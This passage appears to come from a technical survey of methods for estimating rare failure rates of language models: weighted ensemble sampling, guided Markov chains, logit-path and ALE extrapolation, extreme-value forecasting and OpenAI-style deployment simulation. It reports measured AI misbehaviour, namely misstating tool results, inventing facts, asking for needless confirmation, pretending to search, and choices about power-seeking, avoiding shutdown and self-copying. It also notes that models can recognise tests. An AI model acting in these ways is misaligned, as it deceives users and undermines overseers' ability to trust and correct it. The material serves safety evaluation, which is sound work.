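Suppose a model starts to comply with a request in 1% of its answers, and 1% of those become failures, so the failure probability is 0.0001. The evaluator starts with 1,000 answers and regroups them once, after the first sentence. A typical run looks like this:

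| | Started to comply | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answers | 10 | 990 |
| Total weight | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Places after regrouping | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each place | 0.00002 | 0.00198 |
| Failures among the finished answers | 5 | 0 |

The five failures have a total weight of 0.0001, which matches the true failure probability. Over repeated runs, the estimate has a relative error of about 56%. Directly sampling 1,000 complete answers gives a relative error of 316%, and reducing that to 56% would take about 32,000 answers.

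### Why the grouping cannot bias the estimate

Take a partial answer with weight w in a group that has total weight W and n places. Each place goes to this partial answer with probability w/W and has weight W/n. The expected weight of all its copies is therefore

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w,

which is what it had before. The target model writes every continuation, so regrouping doesn't change the expected weight of any complete answer, or of the failures. This is true even if the groups are random.

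The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that a group with probability π and a share α of the places adds

(π²/α) × (U + V)/N

to the variance at each regrouping. U measures how much the next stretch of text can change an answer's chance of failing, and V measures how much that chance already differs between members of the group. (The first stretch of text, before any regrouping, adds a further term.) In the example, the compliant group has π = 0.01 and α = 0.5, so it adds only a fiftieth of what it would add with 1% of the places. The refusals' contribution doubles, but it was zero to begin with.

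The grouping helps less if some refusals also turn into failures. Suppose one refusal in 10,000 later gives the harmful information anyway, so the true failure probability is about 0.0002. About 95% of runs would miss these failures and give estimates near 0.0001, and the rest would give estimates of about 0.002 or more. Direct sampling with 1,000 answers would also miss them about 91% of the time, so the grouping does limited harm. It only halves the number of places given to refusals, whereas a badly chosen proposal model can make a form of failure thousands of times rarer.

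Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the model's internal activations, which may hold information about how the answer will continue. They switch to a judge's score of the unfinished text later, because that score gives little information when the answer is only a few words long.

### Comparison with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies and drops partial answers, but it uses *twist functions* to change how the model continues them. These functions estimate how promising each partial answer is and raise the probability of tokens that lead towards the event. Importance weights correct for the change. The aim is for partial answers of every length to follow the distribution they would have among answers that end in the event (*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2024). Learning the twist functions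 from yes-or-no labels requires examples of the event.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated the probability that a continuation of a story about an old cabinet would pass a toxicity threshold, which happens about once in 80,000 continuations. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The efficiency figures below compare the squared spread of repeated estimates with that of direct sampling. The figures for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steered proposals are calculated from the reported spreads.

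| Method | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, selected activation-based grouping | 2.2 |
| Steered proposals of Angell and colleagues | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 0.2 |

By this measure, most of the methods did worse than direct sampling, and even a well-chosen grouping only doubled its efficiency. However, the selected version returned zero much less often, an advantage that the squared spread obscures. It did so in about 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of answers would do so in 84%.

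The paper puts more weight on how close each method's average estimate came to the reference value. The errors were 4% for this grouping, 10% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 35% for steering. These differences mean little because the reference value has a relative error of about 28%, since it comes from about 13 toxic answers among a million.

The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 1,024 samples. For three categories of request with failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the activation-based version's average estimates were 14%, 16% and 26% away from the reference values, closer than either competitor's. But direct sampling with the same budget should have been about as consistent in the first two categories, where failures are common.

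Other researchers have had little success with twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events. Yang and colleagues tried a version that scores partial answers by looking two tokens ahead, without learned twist functions. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of direct sampling, partly because repeated copying left too few distinct partial answers.

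Four of the five researchers behind the weighted ensemble study had proposed another remedy in August 2026, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It trains the twist functions on answers with progressively higher classifier scores, so learning can begin before any answer fails. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) left it out of their comparison of sampling methods in *PosteriorBench* because it needs a graded score and they gave every method only yes-or-no labels. They did test ordinary learned twist functions, which, for the same amount of compute, did no better than fine-tuning the model on examples of the event.

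### Changing the definition of failure

Evaluators often revise what counts as a failure after collecting samples, for example when they find that the judge missed something. Weighted ensemble samples remain usable because the finished answers, with their weights, still represent the target model. The evaluator can relabel the answers and add up the weights of the failures again.

A proposal model concentrates on failures under the old definition. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal proposal for that definition never produces the newly added failures, which biases the reused estimate. A real proposal usually gives the new failures some probability, so its estimate can remain unbiased in principle, but most runs may still give estimates that are too low.

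They tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. With the samples they had already drawn, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 0.00011 and the steered proposals gave 0.00012, both about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble estimates were within 14% of the reference, and those that used activations were within about 2%. The lower threshold adds milder cases of the same behaviour, but for a new kind of failure that the grouping had not favoured, weighted ensemble sampling might do no better than direct sampling.

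### Markov chains guided by a score

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a complete text and rewrites it repeatedly. At each step, a program cuts the text at a random point and the model writes a new ending. The program keeps the new version if its score is higher, and if the score falls by d, it keeps the new version with probability e^(−λd), where λ sets the strength of the search. In the long run, the texts follow the model's own distribution multiplied by e^(λ × score). The researchers run this process at several strengths and in both directions, then combine the samples to recover the original probabilities.

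They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read, or text to which it assigns very high or very low probability. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure. The researchers had no independent reference values in that range. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100%. They concluded that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

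Yang and colleagues then applied the method to five single-token events on GPT-2 Small:

| Reference probability | Markov-chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 134,000 |
| 1 in 560,000 | 0 | 1 in 410,000 |
| 1 in 8.5 million | 0 | 1 in 10.7 million |
| 1 in 69 million | 0 | 1 in 78 million |

The chains never produced the three rarest tokens, although they had 1.38 times the compute of a full Iterative Unalignment estimate, including training. The researchers warn that chains can pass the standard convergence check without finding the event. The check compares the chains with one another, and chains that have all missed the event can still agree.

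The two studies used the method under very different conditions. Dorman and colleagues generated about eight million texts for each score and ran 40,000 steps per chain at each strength, while Yang and colleagues allowed 128,000 texts per event and 1,219 steps. Dorman and colleagues also guided the search with the same score they were measuring, and this score could change gradually. Yang and colleagues measured whether a token appeared, but guided the search with that token's average log-probability, at strengths up to 1. If a text makes the token ten times as likely at every position, a strength of 1 favours that text by only a factor of ten, which is weak pressure towards a one-in-a-million event. Longer chains or stronger guidance might have found more of the tokens.

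Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that when an event almost never occurs, the search needs a smooth score that correlates well with it. With a yes-or-no score, all texts without the event score the same, so the search accepts every rewrite that still lacks the event and gets no guidance towards it. An advantage of the basic method is that it needs only the model's texts, not token probabilities or internal activations, although in practice the host must also let the evaluator continue a partly written answer.

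### From artificial events to harmful answers

A token's probability is an almost ideal stand-in because it is easy to read off at every position, unlike the probability that an answer will turn out to contain usable instructions for a crime. Yang and colleagues did not test a stand-in for harm as judged by a language model, and their longest answers had 50 tokens.

The benchmark by Xun and colleagues partly bridges the gap between the two. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent chat model, and used text patterns to find behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese. This gave 21 tasks with known probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The benchmark measures how closely a proposal's examples of the behaviour match the target's. They tested steering, system prompts and several kinds of training, but not Iterative Unalignment,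 weighted ensemble sampling or Markov chains.

None of the tested methods was accurate while using few model calls. On one task, swearing in reply to a question about slang, the divergence from the target's distribution was 25 for the selected system prompt and 3 for a model fine-tuned on real examples. By the sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the system prompt would need roughly e^25 samples, or tens of billions, and the fine-tuned model about twenty. But building the fine-tuned model took 3.7 million model calls. Roughly three million of these were ordinary answers, which would contain about 170 cases of swearing, enough to estimate the probability to within about 8% by counting, without a proposal.

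Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only a language-model judge could recognise, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a human body, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Both occur more than once in 5,000 answers, but every method did worse on them than on the short tasks, partly because the divergence adds up over a longer answer. For encouraging suicide, even an explicit instruction never raised the rate to the 10% the benchmark requires. On two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the methods that need no training also stayed far from the target's distribution.

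The mathematical guarantees also hold for large models, but the large savings may not, because they depend on having a good guide. The reference values for Llama-3.1-8B come from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which is too few to confirm an estimate of one in a million.

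## Measuring where failures are common and extrapolating back

An evaluator who has no failures from the target model can still measure how often related models fail. The evaluator builds a series of models that runs in small steps from one that fails often to the target, measures the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolates the trend to the target. Suppose the first four models fail on 20%, 5%, 1.25% and 0.31% of their answers to a prompt. Each step divides the rate by four, so the logarithms of the rates lie on a straight line. If the target is five steps past the fourth model and the trend continues, its failure probability is about three in a million. A few thousand answers are enough to estimate the first four rates, whereas sampling the target directly would take about 330,000 answers on average to produce one failure.

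Engineers make similar estimates when they test products under unusual stress. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre and tested at 170 to 220. The fitted trend implied that the insulation would last about 23 times as long at 120 as at 170. Escobar and Meeker say such an extrapolation needs support from physical theory or from long experience with similar products. Little of either exists so far for language models, so the main evidence comes from comparing extrapolated failure rates with direct counts.

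### Logit-path extrapolation

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the AI research company Goodfire, describes a way to make failures more common by amplifying the changes training made to a model. In one test, a small model trained on partly bad medical advice gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, and about once in 30 after amplification. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect unwanted behaviour and warns that it would overestimate how common the behaviour is.

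Logit-path extrapolation, published in May 2026, bases a measurement on a related idea. It used Qwen 3 4B as the target, together with a version altered to refuse much less often. At each token, it mixed the two models' logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, in a chosen proportion. Gradually changing the proportion produced a path from the altered model to the target.

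The test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. For each request, the program started near the target and moved towards the altered model, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half complied. It then moved back towards the target, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stopped when none complied. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates below 50% and extended the line to the target.

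The developers report that the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling. This figure reflects how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its estimated probabilities are. The developers took the requests that the target never complied with in 100 answers and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They then measured how often a request with at least one compliance got a higher estimate than a request with none. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change this score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* recommends measures that separately weigh overestimates, which cause false alarms, and underestimates, which hide real failures.

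The stopping rule could also make the estimates too high. If the true rate at one step is 0.2%, 100 answers include a failure only 18% of the time. When they do, the measured rate is at least 1%, and otherwise the fit leaves that step out. The fitted line therefore tends to fall too slowly.

The developers acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. It should hold when a single token decides whether an answer fails, because mixing the scores then multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at each step. When failures are rare, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability changes at a steady rate. The line flattens as the probability approaches 100%, so the fit leaves out high rates. When many tokens matter, the mathematics doesn't guarantee a straight line.

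### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) builds on this approach with a method that needs labels at only one point on the path. Developers who have fine-tuned a model to make a particular failure rarer can use it to estimate how often that failure occurs before and after fine-tuning.

Their running example is a short Python function that checks whether a supplied secret token matches the expected one. An ordinary equality test is insecure because its running time can reveal how much of a guess is right. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a comparison that takes the same time for every guess. A program checks each answer and counts an ordinary equality test as a failure. Two thousand answers from either version of the model usually contain no failures, so they can't show whether the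 fine-tuning helped.

The path comes from the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities. The fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original is at 0. Positive values continue past the original in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, which makes the insecure comparison more common. In a first attempt, the researchers labelled 4,096 answers at four points between 3.0 and 4.5 and fitted a line. The line's estimates for both models were within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that used 87 times as many answers. However, the researchers chose the four points by eye and describe the result as partly luck.

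### Choosing where to measure without labels

The full method replaces this choice with a scan that needs no labels. At each of a dozen or more points, it samples about 128 answers and estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the amplified model and the original. Suppose that amplification changed only how often the model fails, and not which failing or safe answers it writes. If the original fails with probability q and the amplified model with probability P, then

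D = P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

D stops rising at −ln q once the amplified model always fails. For example, a plateau at 9.2 would mean that q is 0.0001, and each smaller value of D would then give a value of P.

Real amplification also changes which failing answers the model writes. This raises the plateau and makes q look too small, so the researchers use the resulting curve only to decide where to measure. They find the highest stretch where the logarithm of the approximate failure rate rises steadily, and measure at its upper end. Failures are common there, but the curve has not yet started to flatten. In the running example, this point was 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 new answers failed.

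### Finding the slope from one batch

A line through one point needs a slope, which the method gets from the failures themselves. Let p_α(y) be the probability of an answer y at point α on the path. The failure probability P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing answers. Differentiating its logarithm gives

slope of ln P(α) = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × slope of ln p_α(y), summed over the failing answers.

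Reichherzer and colleagues call the last factor the answer's score. It is the rate at which the log of the answer's probability changes along the path. The fraction p_α(y)/P(α) is the answer's share of all failures. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average score of a random failure, and the failures in the batch give an unbiased estimate of it.

For example, suppose a model can fail in only two ways, with probabilities 0.08 and 0.04 and scores 2 and 0.5. The slope is then

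(0.08 × 2 + 0.04 × 0.5)/0.12 = 1.5.

The program can calculate the scores from token probabilities that it already needs for sampling. For each token, it takes the difference between the log-probabilities under the original and fine-tuned models, then subtracts the average difference over all the tokens that the amplified model could have written there. The sum over the answer is its score. With the failure rate and slope at the measured point, the estimate for a target is

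ln P(target) = ln P(measured point) − distance × slope.

### Results on 41 targets

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 targets, each of which is the failure probability of one model on one fixed prompt. Of these, 29 involve short expressions like the running example. The other 12 involve complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests on generated code. The paper also gives a formula for the average failure probability over a set of prompts, but none of the 41 targets tests it. (The logit-path study estimated each request separately too.)

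Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The smallest failure probabilities were a few in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 labelled answers and could be used for both versions of a model. The scans added about 1,700 to 2,600 unlabelled answers per batch on average. In a related set of 49 short-expression targets, sampling 1,024 answers directly per target would have shown no failures for 30 targets.

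Taking the slope from the scores also worked better than fitting a line to several measured rates. With the same total number of labels, a four-point fit had a typical error of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the single batch.

The count of 37 successes excludes one function task. At the point chosen by the scan, 698 of 1,024 answers failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the task's two failure probabilities by factors of 11 and 71. The method gives no estimate when more than half the batch fails, but the researchers added this rule after they had collected the direct counts for that task. Without the rule, the result would have been 37 of 43. They also excluded targets with fewer than five failures in the direct count, so the test provides little evidence about even rarer failures. All the tests used short code answers from versions of Qwen3-8B.

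### Extrapolating or reweighting

The program can also compute an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch by reweighting the batch's failures to the target. This estimate doesn't rely on a straight-line fit, but it can miss forms of failure that the amplified model rarely produces. On the short expressions, where failures take a single form, the typical error was 1.36 for extrapolation and 1.35 for reweighting. Choosing the point with a labelled pilot, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced reweighting's error to 1.19 but required about four times as many labels.

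The functions could fail in several ways, and the two methods often disagreed on them. The table shows six of the 12 targets, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means perfect agreement. The third column gives the share of each target's failures whose program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

| Task and model | Direct failure probability | Failures also seen in amplified model | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
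|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File loading, later version | 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, latest version | 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, later version | 0.00009 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Input patterns, later version | 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting did better when the amplified model wrote nearly all of the target's failing programs, and extrapolation did better when many were missing from its output. An evaluator can't use this to choose a method in advance, because computing the third column requires a large set of failures from the target.

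The file-loading task shows how fine-tuning can change the kind of failure. The developers trained the model to avoid a file loader that can run code hidden in a file. In every failure sampled directly from the later two versions, the model used the safe loader but mishandled an error, which the benchmark also counts as a security failure. The trend probably came mostly from failures with the unsafe loader. If so, the accurate estimate for the earlier of these two versions was partly luck, and the estimate for the later one was about eight times too low.

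Extrapolation and reweighting also work best with measurements taken at different points. Extrapolating from the points that suited reweighting best raised the typical error from 1.36 to 134, because the curve had already begun to flatten there.

### How a small error in the slope grows

An error in the slope matters more the further the target is from the measured point. Suppose that 12% of answers fail at 4.5 and the true slope is 1.5. These are the estimates if the slope is right or off by 0.2:

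| Estimated slope | Original model, 4.5 steps away | Fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.7 | 1 in 17,500 | 1 in 96,000 |

An error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.2, over one step and by e^1.1, or about 3, over 5.5 steps. With 124 failures, the standard error of the slope would be 0.2 if the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2. A 95% interval for the fine-tuned model's failure probability would then run from about one-ninth of the estimate to almost nine times the estimate. More failures in the batch would narrow the interval.

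Engineers have the same difficulty with accelerated tests. In the insulation example, lifetime depends on voltage raised to a power, which the engineers estimated as −9. Escobar and Meeker calculate that a power of −7 would reduce the predicted gain in lifetime from 23-fold to 11-fold, and a power of −11 would raise it to 46-fold. They also quote another engineer, who considers factors of ten reasonable but says that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". In the worked example above, the extrapolation from 12% to 1 in 32,000 covers a factor of almost 4,000.

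### When the curve bends

The interval in the last example allows for random error in the measured rate and slope, but it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the target. Reichherzer and colleagues derive a limit on the total error in the logarithm of the estimate:

error ≤ error in ln(rate) + distance × error in slope + ½ × C × distance²,

where C is the largest curvature anywhere between the measured point and the target. Ordinary intervals leave out the last term because the batch contains no information about the curve further along the path. Suppose the slope becomes shallower by 0.1 with each step towards the target. Over 5.5 steps, the last term is 1.5, and the estimate is about 4.5 times too low. Sampling a million answers at the measured point wouldn't reduce this error.

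The function tests show that the omission matters. Reichherzer and colleagues give a 95% interval for the ratio between each extrapolated estimate and the direct count. Five of the 12 intervals exclude 1, although on average fewer than one should.

A second kind of failure can produce such a bend. Suppose that at the measured point one kind has a probability of 0.12 and a slope of 2, while another has a probability of 0.0001 and a slope of 0.2. After 5.5 steps towards the target, the first has fallen to 0.000002 and the second only to 0.000033. The second kind now causes nearly all the failures, but it had only a 10% chance of appearing in the batch of 1,024 answers. If it didn't appear, extrapolation gives an estimate about 17 times too low. Reweighting the same batch gives almost the same wrong value, so agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out this error.

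Extrapolating over longer distances can produce enormous errors. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) compares two estimates of the chance that a simulated aircraft hits the ground. Extrapolating from exaggerated conditions gave about 10^−41, while a method that searched for the dangerous conditions gave about 10^−21 with a similar amount of computing. The researchers could not explain the difference.

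One possible check is to estimate the curvature at the measured point. The curvature equals the variance of the failures' scores minus a term that the program can calculate from the token probabilities. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest using the curvature to decide when to withhold an estimate, although their current procedure doesn't do this. This check can show that a curve has begun to flatten near 100%, but it can't detect a bend closer to the target.

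Labelling a second batch of answers, sampled part of the way to the target, tests the line more directly. In the worked example with a slope of 1.5, the line predicts about six failures in 1,000 answers two steps closer to the target. If the slope became shallower by 0.1 per step, the expected number would be about seven. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take more than 10,000 answers, even though the same bend makes the final estimate 4.5 times too low. Escobar and Meeker similarly warn that accelerated tests usually have little power to detect any but the most serious faults in a model.

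By reading the failures at several points along the path, an evaluator can notice changes in the kind of failure that counts alone don't show. Escobar and Meeker describe tests of insulation and light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared only at the highest stress. For the diodes, including those results had led to physically impossible estimates of lifetime under normal use. A model's failures may similarly change as the path approaches the target, for example from an unsafe file loader to a mishandled error. If they do, a trend measured on the first kind gives little reason to trust the estimate for the second.

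An evaluator can also avoid straight-line extrapolation by sampling at several points and combining the results with importance weights, as Dorman and colleagues do with searches guided in different ways. This takes more samples, and each important kind of failure still has to appear at one of the points.

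## From tested prompts to deployed use

The methods so far estimate failure probabilities for prompts that an evaluator has already chosen. Even exact values for a thousand prompts would not give the model's failure rate in use, because users mostly send prompts that nobody has tested. That rate is an average over everything users send:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of traffic from prompt c) × p(c).

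A test set with equal numbers of weapons and cooking requests gives the two subjects equal weight, but users may send a thousand cooking requests for every one about weapons. An evaluator who knows the real proportions can correct for this by reweighting each subject's average failure probability. Differences in wording are harder to correct for, because a paraphrase can change a request's failure probability by orders of magnitude, and nobody can list all the wordings in advance. Evaluators usually treat the tested prompts as a random sample of what users will send.

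### Forecasting the worst of many new prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use up to a thousand tested prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among tens of thousands of new ones. They call a prompt's failure probability its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A batch of n new prompts contains one such prompt on average, so Q(n) is a rough forecast of the highest failure probability in the batch.

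With 1,000 tested prompts, an evaluator can read Q(100) off the data but not Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that predicts floods larger than any on record. Its central result is that the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution, whatever the draws themselves look like (provided that it settles down at all). Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel family, for the score

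ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Under this assumption, the share S of prompts with scores above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale when ψ is large:

ln S = aψ + b, with a below zero.

Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides the logarithm of the highest failure probability by a constant factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10^−8 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4, so the exponent halves. The forecast is then 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for 100,000. A model that looks safe on every tested prompt could fail one time in ten on some prompt in wider use.

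Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. They acknowledge that using only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries, then forecast three quantities for up to roughly a thousand times as many. The table shows the forecasts' average log-scale errors as factors and compares the method with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

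| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the new queries | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability, from 1,000 tested | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure with one answer per query, from 1,000 tested | 20 times | 320 times |

The average error of 50 times overstates the practical error because it includes many probabilities too small to matter, some of them near 10^−40. Confusing 10^−30 with 10^−32 counts as a hundredfold error, although neither event would ever happen. For the highest failure probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The paper also reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts, so the extreme-value method is less likely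 to give false reassurance.

All these forecasts assume that the tested and new queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method also gives no uncertainty interval around its forecast.

### One fixed sentence as a stand-in for failure

Jones and colleagues could measure probabilities near 10^−40 because they mostly computed them directly instead of sampling answers. They wrote one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence, or with a key word at the right place in it. This takes a single run of the model per query.

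The probability of a fixed sentence doesn't include responses that give the same information in a different order or with one word changed. If the fixed sentence is harmful, its probability is a lower limit on the query's failure probability, which could be many orders of magnitude higher. The gap can also vary between queries. For example, a query that leads the model to reply with a long numbered list may make the fixed sentence almost impossible but a harmful answer likely. The ten queries with the highest scores may therefore not be the ten most dangerous.

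In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Predictions of the highest failure probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This result is encouraging, but 100 answers can't measure failure probabilities much below 1%, so the check covers only fairly common failures. A refusal that mentions the key word would also count as a failure.

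The stand-in problem does not arise for multiple-choice questions, because the probability of the bad option is the failure probability. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet such questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. Estimates of the highest probability were off by an average factor of about 1.15, or 1.5 on questions where no tested system prompt had made the bad option more likely than not. The researchers point out that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

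Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover every answer that the judge would flag. If F(t) is the share of prompts with failure probabilities of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment to a test group and used the estimates for that group as F. The resulting predictions closely matched the results for the other 70% at a range of thresholds.

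This test was easier than forecasting for new users. The split was random across paraphrases, and each request had 25, so almost certainly every request had paraphrases in both groups. The result therefore covers new wordings of familiar requests, and holding out whole requests would show whether it extends to new requests. The held-out group was also only about 2.3 times as large as the test group. Importance sampling supplied the values for both groups, so a form of failure that the proposal model rarely produces would be missing from both.

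### Above the highest estimate

Angell and colleagues used the observed shares without fitting an extreme-value distribution. This works for thresholds that many tested prompts exceed. For a threshold above the highest tested value, F(t) is 1, so the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding it, however many new prompts arrive.

The true chance can be close to certainty. If m tested and n new prompts come from the same distribution, each of the m + n prompts is equally likely to have the highest failure probability. The chance that a new prompt beats all the tested ones is therefore

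n/(m + n).

If 1,000 tested prompts and 100,000 new ones come from the same distribution, the probability that the new prompts include the highest failure probability is 100,000/101,000, or about 99%. Neither this calculation nor the test data show directly how far the new maximum might exceed the old one. If none of the 1,000 tested prompts exceeds a threshold, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the share of prompts that do, which would be 300 of the next 100,000. An extreme-value fit gives a more specific answer only by assuming a shape for the unobserved tail of the distribution.

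Sampling noise distorts rankings of raw rates, and it also distorts an extreme-value fit, which treats the noise as differences between prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a failure probability of 1%, and the evaluator draws 100 answers to each. Typically, about three of the ten highest raw rates will be 5% and the other seven will be 4%. A line through their scores forecasts a maximum of about 10% among 100,000 prompts, ten times the true value.

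The check on Claude 3.5 Haiku may hide this error, because its reference values were also the highest of many raw rates, so they would be too high for the same reason. Sampling new answers to the top ten prompts would expose it. Importance sampling reduces the noise if the proposal model is good, but one answer with a very large weight can put an ordinary prompt at the top of the list.

### Replaying real conversations

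A developer with an earlier model in use already has a sample of what people send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses such a sample to forecast failure rates for a new model:

1. Draw recent conversations at random, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
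3. Use a model as judge to label each answer for 20 kinds of failure.
4. Take the share of answers with each label as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real answers from the new model and compare the rates.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They first looked at the results from real use the next day. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which the team registered after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had seen the results.

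OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. The separate rates Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 give the same median error. The table shows failures per 100,000 answers for five of the 20 categories.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
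| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last forecast was 21 times too low. Four others were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

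Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 gives a median error of about 1.5, similar to the simulation's. On the statistical test chosen in advance, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It did come closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about those categories, but choosing them after the fact favours any method over one that predicts no change.

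The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than tests on prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the tests got it right in seven.

### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of new prompts from the effect of an imperfect simulation. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period when it was deployed, so the prompts matched real use and any remaining error came from the simulation. The imperfect simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. They calculate that without the simulation error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Likely causes of the simulation error include differences between the test software and the live service,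 and tools such as web search that return different results later.

The mix of conversations therefore changed little enough between these two releases for old prompts to remain useful. A new product feature or a change in who uses the model could shift the mix more. When 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were used instead of recent ones, the average error over three releases rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Failure rates also varied from week to week for the same deployed model, often by more than they changed between models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this.

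Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

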